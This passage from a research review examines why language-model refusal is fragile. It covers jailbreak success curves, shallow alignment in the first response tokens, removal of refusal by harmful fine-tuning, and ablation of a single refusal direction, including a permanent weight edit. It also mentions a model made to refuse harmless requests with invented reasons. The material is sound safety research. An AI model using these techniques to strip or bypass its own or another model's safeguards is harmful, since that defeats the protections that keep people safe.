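Their explanation depends on the hardest requests. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest chance of success on a single try across all requests. If some requests have chances arbitrarily close to zero, then $\mu=0$ and only the power law remains. If even the hardest request has a fixed chance above zero, then $\mu=-\ln(1-p_{\min})$. For $p_{\min}=0.1\%$, the exponential factor is about 0.90 after 100 tries, which would be easy to miss on a plot, and about 0.00005 after 10,000. On this account, strong added text raises the minimum chance of success for every request, while weak added text leaves some requests with almost no chance.

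Halder and colleagues also built a mathematical model, based on the physics of spin glasses, in which such a floor can arise. Spin glasses are magnetic materials that have many low-energy states because their atoms pull on one another in random, conflicting ways. In the model, a response is a string of binary choices, and low-energy strings are more likely. These strings form clusters, and the model labels some of the heaviest clusters unsafe. The added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls responses towards the unsafe clusters. A weak field gives a power law, and a strong one gives exponential growth.

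*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly consistent behaviour in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, across several attacks and sets of requests. Stronger models were less affected. Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from a power law under attack, while a stronger model from OpenAI did not. The spin-glass model shows that one simple system can produce both kinds of curve, but this is weak evidence that language models work the same way. The formula requires only a lower bound on $p$, which many mechanisms could produce.

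### A model of refusal as a barrier

Marco Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and the crossover in *Escaping Alignment*. His model also borrows from physics, but it makes more predictions that experiments can test. It treats a harmful answer as an escape over a barrier, much as a molecule needs enough energy to react. For a given request and a given random change to it, the chance of a harmful answer at temperature $T$ is

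$$p=e^{-A-h/T},$$

capped at one. The fixed part of the barrier, $A$, depends only on the request. The variable part, $h$, also depends on the random change, and it follows an exponential distribution, so that small values are common and large ones rare.

Five numbers then describe a model under a given kind of change: the average and spread of $A$ across requests, the average and spread of the (logarithmic) rate that sets how large $h$ tends to be, and the correlation between the fixed and variable parts.

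Biroli fitted these numbers to five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For the two main models, he used 400 requests, 100 random changes to each request and 300 responses to each changed request. Most of the changes were random noise added to the vectors that represent the request's tokens, which requires access to the model's internals. In a smaller run with ordinary changes to the characters, the equations fitted about as well, but the five numbers differed.

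The table gives the fitted values at temperature 1. The third column is the typical average size of $h$, and the last column is the typical chance of success per try that the total barrier implies.

| Model | Fixed part | Variable part | Chance per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.56 | 0.13 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.14 | 8.1 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.81 | 2.5 | 4.6% |
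| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.68 | 0.40 | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 7.2 | 6.4% |

The first two rows compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, under the same amount of noise. The base model has almost no barrier, and fine-tuning raises both parts of it. The barrier therefore comes from training, not the architecture, although fine-tuning also taught the model much besides refusal. The other rows are little help in judging which model is safest, because Biroli adjusted the noise for each model to aim for a typical chance of between 1% and 5%.

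Gemma's barrier is nearly all fixed, so one random change is about as likely to succeed as another, whereas Llama's is nearly all variable, so most changes are unlikely to succeed and a few remove most of the resistance. The Llama developers used offline preference optimisation and the Gemma developers used reinforcement learning, but the models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that the training method is the reason.

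A large variable part protects a model less than its size suggests. Averaged over random changes, it adds only $\ln(1+\bar h/T)$ to the barrier, where $\bar h$ is its average size. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an average of 8.1 adds about 2.2, because the few changes with a small $h$ produce nearly all the successes. According to the equation, random rewording can therefore succeed by finding a small $h$, which repeated sampling of one prompt can't do.

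The two parts should also respond differently to temperature, because only $h$ is divided by $T$. For 100 requests to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli used results at temperature 1 to predict success at four other temperatures. The prediction errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller when $A$ was kept fixed than when the whole barrier scaled with temperature. This is good evidence that, in that one model, some part of the barrier doesn't change with temperature.

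### Which curve fits best

In the fits, the total barrier follows a bell curve across requests, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than they would be under a Beta distribution. The unanswered share therefore falls with an exponent that rises with the number of tries instead of staying fixed. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

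A rise in the exponent at small $N$ would not by itself count against a Beta distribution, because the exponent in the exact Beta formula also starts low, climbs until $N$ is well above $b$, and then settles at $a$. But Biroli found no sign that the measured exponent was settling.

He also compared how well each method could use at most 100 random changes per request to predict the share of requests still unanswered after up to 10,000. On the two main models, the barrier model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta fit of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. A plain power law was off by a factor of between 1.4 and 20, depending on the model and the judge. The comparison is reasonably fair because, although the barrier model has more parameters, its curve depends on only two numbers when there is one response per change, as the Beta curve does. The barrier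 model also predicted better than the Beta fit on requests left out of the fitting.

The differences between these curves are small in absolute terms. When 5% of requests remain unanswered, a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.9 would be 2.6% or 9.5%. An error of that size matters to a developer who worries about the most dangerous requests, but all the curves predict that thousands of independent tries will get answers to most requests on models of this kind.

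Halder and colleagues reported a crossover, which Biroli attributes to small sets of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once a search has succeeded on all the others, the average follows that request's curve, which is exponential. When Biroli drew random subsets of his 400 requests, each subset's curve eventually departed from the general pattern, later for larger subsets. Schaeffer and colleagues give a closely related explanation for Llama 3 8B, but they attribute the absence of hard requests to the model, though a larger set might have contained some.

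The two sides share most of their mathematics and agree that the hardest request in a set determines the exponential part. They disagree about whether the chance of success on that request would keep falling towards zero as the set grew. Biroli's subsets suggest that it would for random noise, but he didn't test the crafted text that Halder and colleagues used, which might create a real floor. Their comparison of requests with and without this text doesn't settle the question, because anything that raises the chance on the hardest request also brings a finite-set crossover into the range the experiment can measure. Repeating their experiment with larger and larger sets of requests would help to settle it, since $\mu$ would stay the same if there were a true floor.

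### What the judges counted

A judge's false alarms can also produce a crossover, because they give every request a minimum apparent chance of success. Biroli checked for this by labelling 500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the responses his main judge flagged were harmful. The figure was 79% for a stricter judge and 88% for responses that both judges flagged.

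The main judge was least reliable on the 20 hardest requests, where accuracy mattered most. Only 2 of the 97 responses that it alone had flagged there were harmful. The crossover on that model came after about 110 tries with this judge, which probably reflects the judge's mistakes more than the model's behaviour. With the stricter judge, the fitted curve put the crossover at about 20,000 tries. Halder and colleagues used Mistral-7B as their judge, and a steady rate of false alarms from it would look just like the floor in their formula.

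The judges also missed harmful answers. In a sample of 96 responses that both judges had passed, 3 were harmful. At that rate, they would have missed about 119,000 harmful answers among the 3.8 million responses they passed, out of 4 million in the run. Scaling up in the same way gives about 29,000 harmful answers among the responses that at least one judge flagged. The sample is too small to estimate the true rate precisely, but it shows that the barrier heights in the table could be too high or too low.

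The shape of the curve holds up better. When Biroli repeated the fits with the stricter judge, and again counting only responses that both judges had flagged, the barriers rose but the forecasts stayed at least as accurate. Under the strictest rule, 10,000 tries got no answer to 39 of the 400 requests on one model and 43 on the other. Those requests may have chances below about 1 in 3,000, or no chance at all. Using a Beta distribution, or a bell curve for the barrier, assumes that the chance is small but not zero.

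### What chance leaves unexplained

This mathematics takes the values of $p$ as given. It doesn't explain why $p$ should be around 1% or 0.1% rather than one in a billion. At one in a billion, 10,000 tries would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

Refusal may stay uncertain partly because training does little to remove the last small chance of failure. In training by imitation, a refusal with a probability of 99.9% already has a loss of only 0.001, so raising the probability further would hardly improve the score. In reinforcement learning, if a model writes 16 responses to a request and each has a 0.1% chance of failing to refuse, a failure would appear only 1.6% of the time, so the reward would seldom penalise it. This could explain a small leftover chance on requests like those in the training data, but not why the chance differs so much between requests. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the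 fitted spread of barriers implies that the chance varies by a factor of about 1,000 across the middle 95% of requests.

This view also doesn't explain why changing the wording helps. The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ doesn't distinguish between randomness in which response the model samples and randomness in which prompt the search tries. The results of Vega and colleagues and of Hughes and colleagues show that the second kind matters. Its effect depends on what share of the prompts near a refused request the model would answer. It is correct to call that share a probability, but the share still needs explaining.

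Biroli's measurements suggest that this second kind of luck can largely be predicted from the model's activations. He trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to predict how much each random change would help. It used the activation at the last token of the changed prompt, before the model had written anything. On requests not seen in training, the probe explained 69% of the variation in $\log p$ between changed versions of the same request ($R^2=0.69$ for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct). It explained none of this variation at the model's input and the most at 80% to 95% of the way through the layers, so the model computes whatever the probe picks up. On Gemma, where the choice of change matters least, the best probe explained only 19%.

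The link appears to be causal. When Biroli pushed the activations hard along the probe's direction, the success rate rose from 6% to 25%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 1%. But pushes of the size that ordinary random changes produce had only about a thirtieth of the expected effect, so random changes must do more than move the activations along that direction.

The view explains least about search with feedback. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts, Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who don't adapt, and *Escaping Alignment* leaves out iterative attacks. If tries were independent, knowing that one had come close would not help with later ones. Yet the tree search that He and colleagues tested did better than best-of-N over the first few calls, although better rewriting may explain some of that lead.

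Wang and colleagues fitted the same kind of success curve to searches with and without feedback, so we can't tell from the curve's shape how much feedback contributes.

Feedback can help only if the loss landscape has a slope, and Biroli's results include some direct evidence of one. When he adjusted the random noise in a request to raise the probe's reading, the success rate rose from 5.6% to 16%, 24% and 38% as the adjustment grew, while equally large adjustments in a random direction changed almost nothing. He adjusted continuous vectors, whereas a search over text can only jump from one token to another. Still, if each try were an independent chance, there would be no reason to expect such a slope.

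## The view that refusal training changes too little of the model

On this view, refusal is easy to get past because refusal training leaves most of the model unchanged. A model that has learned little more than to open with a refusal can still write the harmful answer, so a search only has to prevent that opening. This would also explain why feedback helps a search, which can't be explained by treating each attempt as an independent chance of success. If the opening is nearly all that prevents a harmful answer, a score that tracks the opening tracks nearly everything the search has to change. In one version of the view, training may change only the first few tokens of the response, and in another, a small change to the weights may be enough to remove refusal.

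### Measuring how deep refusal goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of its response. To measure this, they gave a chat model and the base model behind it the same harmful request $x$ and the same harmful answer $y$, one token at a time. At each position $k$, they computed the per-token KL divergence,

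$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose the base model opens with a refusal 30% of the time and the aligned model 99.9% of the time. With only two possible openings, the divergence at the first position is $0.999\ln(0.999/0.3)+0.001\ln(0.001/0.7)\approx1.2$. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the chance of switching to a refusal might be 1% for the base model and 2% for the aligned one, which gives a divergence of only about 0.004.

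The aligned model would rarely write $y$ by itself, so the later values of $D_k$ measure how much safety training still affects the model once a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful instructions, with answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, 2025), where the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later on. Training had therefore changed the later predictions too, but not necessarily in ways that matter for safety, because KL divergence includes every difference between two models' predictions, even differences of style. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the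 aligned model did were mostly formatting, punctuation and common words.

Changing how a response begins provides more direct evidence. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases for 96.1% of the instructions. Qi and colleagues began the responses of base models, which had no safety training, with phrases of this kind and let the models continue. Depending on the phrase, the rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the base Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the base Gemma. Changing the opening alone can therefore reproduce most of what safety training achieves on plain requests.

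Conversely, when the researchers started the chat models' responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in newer models. After 25 such tokens, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens.

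### What a single weak point would mean for a search

Suppose a response is harmful 90% of the time if its first token is not a refusal, and 0.01% of the time if it is. If the first token is a refusal 99.9% of the time, the chance of a harmful response is about 0.1%. Suppose a rewording changes only the chance of a non-refusing first token, raising it from 0.1% to 10%. The chance of a harmful response then rises to about 9%, roughly ninety times as high.

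Deeper refusal would be much harder to search against. Suppose the same model also had a 50% chance of abandoning a harmful answer at each of ten later points. Even if every response began with compliance, only $0.9\times(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.09%, would be harmful. The search would have to change ten more probabilities, and the probability of a compliant opening would be a poor predictor of the other ten.

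Qi and colleagues argue that shallowness explains several failures at once. Repeated sampling sometimes draws an opening that isn't a refusal, and changing the temperature can make this more likely. Searches for adversarial suffixes (text added to the end of a request) are usually designed to make an agreeable opening more probable, and they work because the rest of the answer tends to follow from it. Someone who controls the start of the response can skip the search and write the opening directly. A search that can change only the prompt can't do this, so success rates with supplied openings measure what happens after refusal has failed, not how easily a prompt can make it fail.

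Some successful attacks don't fit this account. In about a fifth of the confirmed successes that Franco read by hand, the start of the response looked safe but the rest was not.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues explain why each main training method teaches refusal mainly at the start of a response. In imitation training, the refusals people write begin with the first words, because it would be odd to write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces the start of a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at stopping partway.

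In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to what the base model can already do. A language model tends to continue a response in the way it began, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. After reading a refusing opening, a base model can usually predict the rest of the refusal, so fine-tuning changes the model little there. In imitation training, the push on the correct token's logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. At $p=0.3$ the push is 0.7, but at $p=0.98$ it is 0.02.

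Their proof assumes that, after some position, the base model gives each next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. The training signal from later positions is then small for both imitation and DPO, so fine-tuning leaves the predictions there close to the base model's. Real models are much less certain. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, which leaves an average training signal of about 0.5. Consistency can therefore explain why training changes predictions at later positions less, but not why it would leave them unchanged.

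The same tendency can also lead to harmful responses after a safe opening. Lyu and colleagues report that two chat models responded harmfully more than 75% of the time when a short harmful passage was inserted partway through a refusal.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning by a different route. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the whole response, given its first $t$ tokens. For a fixed request, the gradient of expected harm is

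$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)\right].$$

Training affects the choice of a token only to the extent that this choice changes how harmful the response is likely to be. If the first token determines whether the response is harmful, $h_t$ is 0 or 1 from then on and no later token can change it, so every later covariance is zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the position after which the tokens no longer affect harm, and argues that shallow training is optimal under such an objective. More data or better optimisation would not make it deeper.

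In practice the horizon is unlikely to be this sharp. An answer that begins with compliance may still turn out vague or useless, so later tokens often affect harm somewhat. Young shows that the gradient at a position is then small if the token there explains little of the variation in harm. The paper is purely mathematical, though, and treats harm as a known function of the response, whereas real training relies on an imperfect reward model. Young also points out that all positions share the same weights, so training on the opening will also change later predictions. Those changes aren't systematically related to harm, which is another reason not to read a later divergence of 0.5 as protection.

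If training changes the model mainly where it decides whether to comply, moving that decision should also move the divergence from the untrained model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before committing to a decision. Its divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. This fits Young's account well, although the evidence comes from a single training design.

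The training data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated preference data at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on the truncated data. They conclude that the difference between preferred and rejected responses often lies mostly in the early tokens. Bach and colleagues instead argue that the training signal generally weakens at later positions. That seems less convincing as a full explanation, because the same kind of training teaches models to write long and accurate answers.

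*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) uses "shallow" to mean that models reject harmful requests without much reasoning about them, which lets disguised requests through. This differs from using the word to mean position in the response, since a model could be shallow in this sense and still be able to stop at any point in an answer.

### Random and targeted changes to the weights

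Whether a small change to the weights undoes refusal training depends very much on the direction of the change, although one might expect small changes to be enough if the training itself changed the weights only slightly.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose a random direction $d$ in the space of weights, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and moved the model from its original weights $\theta$ to $\theta+\alpha d$. For each value of $\alpha$, they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse. The count stayed flat for small $\alpha$ and then rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. All four models had one, though the width and depth varied. Their scores on knowledge and maths tests instead peaked at the original weights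 and declined gradually on either side.

The counting method treated any output without a refusal phrase as a success, so gibberish would count too. Peng and colleagues checked for this and report that the models still wrote fluently where refusal had collapsed.

Yet a very small amount of fine-tuning took the same models out of the basin. After training on 10 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%, and Vicuna-7B's rose from 2.5% to 89.2%. When Peng and colleagues trained on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, the rates stayed close to zero. Qi and colleagues tracked a similar collapse in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 100 harmful examples. The rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The updates changed the predictions for the first few tokens the most, which links refusal's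 dependence on those tokens to how easily small weight changes remove it.

Refusal can survive large random changes and still collapse after a few updates because a random direction almost entirely misses the directions that matter. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the loss of safety after a small change $\Delta\theta$ as

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,$$

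where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's safe responses depend on each direction in the weights. Suppose that a model has 10 billion weights, and that refusal depends equally on 100 directions and not at all on the rest. A random step then puts on average only $100/10^{10}$, or one part in a hundred million, of its squared length into the directions that matter. It would have to be 10,000 times as long as a step aimed at those directions to do the same damage. Fine-tuning on harmful answers follows the gradient, so it is aimed.

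Springer and colleagues cite an earlier pruning experiment that supports this view. Removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of moving a model's weights in random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions on the same scale. For Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left safety unchanged at a modest distance. In the worst direction, which they found by optimisation, even the smallest step they plotted did severe damage. Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Safety held up about as well in the direction of an official update to the model as in random directions, but it held over a shorter distance in the direction of training on an ordinary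 instruction dataset. After ten steps of training on harmful data, refusal collapsed quickly while maths and coding skills survived, because the model had learned to open with agreement.

Chen and colleagues found that changing the weights in the worst direction ruined every ability they tested, so a sudden loss along some direction in weight space is not specific to refusal. A few steps of fine-tuning can remove refusal and leave the rest of the model working, which is better evidence that refusal training changes too little of the model.

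The flat floor of the basin is also partly due to how researchers measure it. Peng and colleagues always took the model's most likely token, and Chen and colleagues found that the landscape became smooth when they scored probabilities instead of marking answers right or wrong. A change to the weights that raised the chance of compliance from 0.01% to 1% would not show up in a test that uses only the most likely response, but it would raise the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries from about 10% to nearly 100%.

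### How fine-tuning removes refusal

It's tempting to think of harmful fine-tuning as scraping off a thin layer of safety training. The directions of the updates don't support this. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the change that turned a base Llama-2-7B into a chat model with the change produced by harmful fine-tuning. If the second simply reversed the first, the cosine similarity between them would be close to −1. It averaged 0.0006, which means that the changes were almost exactly at right angles. Harmful fine-tuning had found another way to remove refusal. (The change from base to chat model also contains everything else that the model learned along the way, so a partial reversal of the safety training could be hard to see.)

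Yang and colleagues describe the basin as narrow because they found that the model stayed safe after large moves along the original training direction but only after small ones along the harmful direction. Only a few of the directions at right angles to the original training direction can be dangerous, though Yang and colleagues treat them all as potentially dangerous. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the original one, and Peng and colleagues found random directions to be safe.

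Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, can also weaken refusal. This is harder to explain if nothing about such training pushes the weights along the few directions that matter for refusal. According to Springer and colleagues, the weights may at first move nearly at right angles to those directions and then turn towards them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Under their assumptions, movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time $t$. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$ early in training. Training for twice as long would then do about 16 times the damage, so refusal would seem to collapse suddenly even though the damage had started slowly.

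Their main experiments test the parts of this theory more than the growth rate. In two small models, $F$ did have a few dominant directions. When they updated all the weights, the update overlapped more with those directions for most of the datasets that damaged safety. The overlap did not predict damage in the same way for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The theory also concerns changes to the weights during training, which don't occur when someone only changes a prompt.

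### Whether fragile weights mean fragile prompts

A system can be easy to break by changing its internals and still be robust to every input. For example, if a program's first line refuses all requests, deleting that line removes refusal, but no wording gets past the line while it is there. So the fact that fine-tuning easily removes refusal doesn't explain why a search over prompts succeeds.

A wide safety basin in the weights also does not protect a model against changes of wording. Qwen2.5-7B has a wide basin in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but in Biroli's experiments, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B typically had about a 1% chance per try of giving a harmful answer when he added random noise to the request.

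Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical link between robustness to changes in the weights and robustness to changes in the input. The model's embedding matrix $W$ turns tokens into vectors. Changing $W$ by $\delta_W$ shifts the vector for an input $x$ by $\delta_W x$, while changing the input by $\delta_x$ shifts it by $W\delta_x$. If the two shifts are equal, the later layers receive the same vector and respond in the same way. A model that tolerates random noise in its weights should therefore also tolerate sufficiently small changes to its input.

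The guarantee is very weak in practice. It applies to a version of the model with random noise added to its weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues give an example with noise of size $\sigma=0.003$ and an average safety score of 0.9. Their formula guarantees a score above 0.5 only if the tokens' vectors move by less than $1.28\sigma$ in total, or about 0.004. Few token substitutions are that small. Chen and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as heuristic, and they explicitly exclude random capitalisation of the kind Hughes and colleagues used, because it changes how the text splits into tokens.

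They also argue the converse, that a damaging change in the weights has a matching damaging change in the input, $\delta_x$. But this $\delta_x$ may not correspond to any real text, and fine-tuning usually changes many layers, not just the embedding.

Peng and colleagues tested both in one small experiment. They took six published jailbreaks for Llama-2-7B-Chat, four of which worked in their setup, and applied them to copies of the model with slightly altered weights. Random changes that left refusal of plain requests intact often stopped these jailbreaks from working, and the same happened with Vicuna. The jailbreaks thus depended on the exact weights, whereas random damage should have made them easier if refusal were just a thin layer over a model that would otherwise comply. Four prompts are far too few to settle the matter, and they came from methods that tune a prompt to a particular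 model, so prompts from a crude search may behave differently.

### What models still register deep in a response

Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence that when a model continues a harmful answer, it still represents the harm but doesn't act on it. They paused models partway through a response, inserted the special markers that normally open the model's turn, and trained a linear classifier on the activations at those markers to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate across several families of models, and it still detected nearly all harmful answers after 2,500 tokens. Classifiers that read the last token of the answer instead did consistently worse.

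On its own, the classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. After 2,500 tokens of harmful text, almost any competent language model should represent what the text is about, with or without refusal training. A classifier can also pick up information that the model never uses when choosing its next token.

The models' behaviour is stronger evidence. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the markers and let each model continue for up to 20 tokens, most of the well-aligned models refused in over 95% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 did so even 500 tokens into a harmful answer, without any further training. The models could therefore still refuse deep in a response, but ordinary generation didn't trigger refusal. The markers recreate the start of a turn, where refusal should be strongest according to the shallow view. The result supports the claim that training ties refusal to the start of a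 response, and counts against the stronger claim that the model no longer detects harm after that point.

A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 refused much less reliably after the markers, yet the classifier still separated harmful from harmless answers in its activations with close to 100% accuracy. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a similar gap after fine-tuning on harmless data. The model kept its internal representation of safety, but changes in the late layers disrupted the path from that representation to a refusal. In both cases, the weak part seems to be the connection between recognising harm and refusing.

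The model may also fail to recognize harm just before it starts to answer, when shallow refusal depends on that recognition. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless conversations, including disguised requests, overlapped heavily just before the response began and separated only as the answer went on. They showed this in a two-dimensional projection of a single layer, which can hide differences in the full activations. But if the overlap is real, some jailbreaks succeed because the model has not clearly detected the harm by the time it chooses its first token.

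## The view that refusal depends on very few internal directions

On this view, a model that detects harm turns that detection into a refusal through a single internal signal. Requests about fraud, poison and harassment may be represented quite differently inside the model, but they all produce this signal, and its strength determines whether the model refuses. A search therefore only has to find wording that weakens the signal, even if other parts of the model still represent the request as harmful.

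The 2024 blog post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* first set out this view. The researchers initially looked for a refusal circuit, the attention heads and MLPs that produce refusal, but found only a rough outline of one. They then looked for a feature, a property that the model represents in its activations. They hypothesized that many harmful instructions produce a single "refusal feature" partway through the model, which then makes the model write a refusal. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

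If refusal depended on a single feature, search would need few tries to get past it. Suppose a random rewording has a 1% chance of pushing the refusal signal below the level that triggers refusal. A search would then need 100 tries on average. If the model had three such signals, each able to trigger refusal alone, and rewording affected them independently, a rewording would suppress all three only about once in a million tries. If refusal instead required all three signals at once, the extra signals would make search easier, and a rewording would succeed about 3% of the time. Search with feedback would also be easier against a single signal, because any change that lowers that signal is progress.

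### Erasing a direction and adding it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested both predictions on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last few tokens before the response. For each layer $l$ and position $i$, they computed the difference in means:

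$$r_i^{(l)}=\mu_{i,\text{harmful}}^{(l)}-\mu_{i,\text{harmless}}^{(l)}.$$

This gave one candidate direction for every combination of layer and position. They tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions, discarded any that changed the response to harmless instructions too much, and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most.

Let $\hat r=r/\lVert r\rVert$ be the chosen direction, scaled to length one. Directional ablation replaces every activation $x$ with

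$$x'=x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x.$$

The number $\hat r^{\top}x$ is the component of $x$ along $\hat r$, and multiplying it by $\hat r$ gives a vector that can be subtracted from $x$. Arditi and colleagues did this subtraction at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could restore the component. To add the direction, they used $x'=x+r$ at every token, but only in the layer that $r$ came from.

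In the earlier two-dimensional example, where $r=(3,4)$, ablation moved a harmful request from $(5,5)$ to $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. A harmless request at $(2,1)$ has a component of 2 along $\hat r$, so ablation moves it to $(2,1)-2\hat r$, which is also $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The two requests differed only along $\hat r$, so anything the model computes from these activations is now the same for both. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation instead gives $(5,5)$, and the model would treat it like the harmful one. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and differ along many of them, so only experiments can show whether ablation removes refusal.

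The same edit can be made permanent without further training. Replacing each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$ prevents the model from writing along $\hat r$. In a later comment on the blog post, the project's supervisor, Neel Nanda, counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face whose names refer to an adaptation of this technique.

### What the edits did to refusal and to other abilities

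Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful requests covering ten kinds of harm, and it sharply reduced refusal in all 13 models. They searched the responses for stock refusal phrases and also used a safety classifier to check for harmful content, so the models had not merely dropped the phrases. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, sometimes for invented reasons. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books on machine learning, saying the technology could be misused.

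These effects replicate well. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used one set of requests to estimate the direction and another to test it. Ablating the direction cut the refusal rate on four models from 92–99% to 2–6%. Ablating a random direction changed nothing, which shows that the models were not simply sensitive to having any component removed.

The direction also works across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful requests into 13 languages and ablated a direction estimated from English alone. Compliance rose substantially in every language. Directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, typically raising compliance to around 90% or more in the three models tested. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. In many languages, however,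 harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated than in English. The view predicts this kind of weakness, because translating a request would weaken the signal without changing the mechanism that responds to it.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusal directions from English and Belarusian transferred broadly, but those from Bashkir and Tajik had little or no effect in any language. The model rarely refused in Bashkir or Tajik, so a difference in means couldn't isolate a refusal signal there, and the result is not strong evidence against a shared direction.

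Ablation did little damage to the models' other abilities. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Every model scored lower on it after ablation, and Llama 3 70B fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which models often decline to discuss, so ablation may have removed some useful caution along with refusal.

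*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar separation in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Ablation removed the model's refusals but barely changed its score on moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75). However, the model refused only 25% of the test requests before ablation, so there was less refusal to remove than in the other experiments.

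Ablation does not remove everything that can make a model refuse. On HarmBench, the edited Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default one. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Llama 2's default prompt spells out what kinds of answer to avoid, so the edited model was probably following those instructions, which it could do without its trained habit of refusing.

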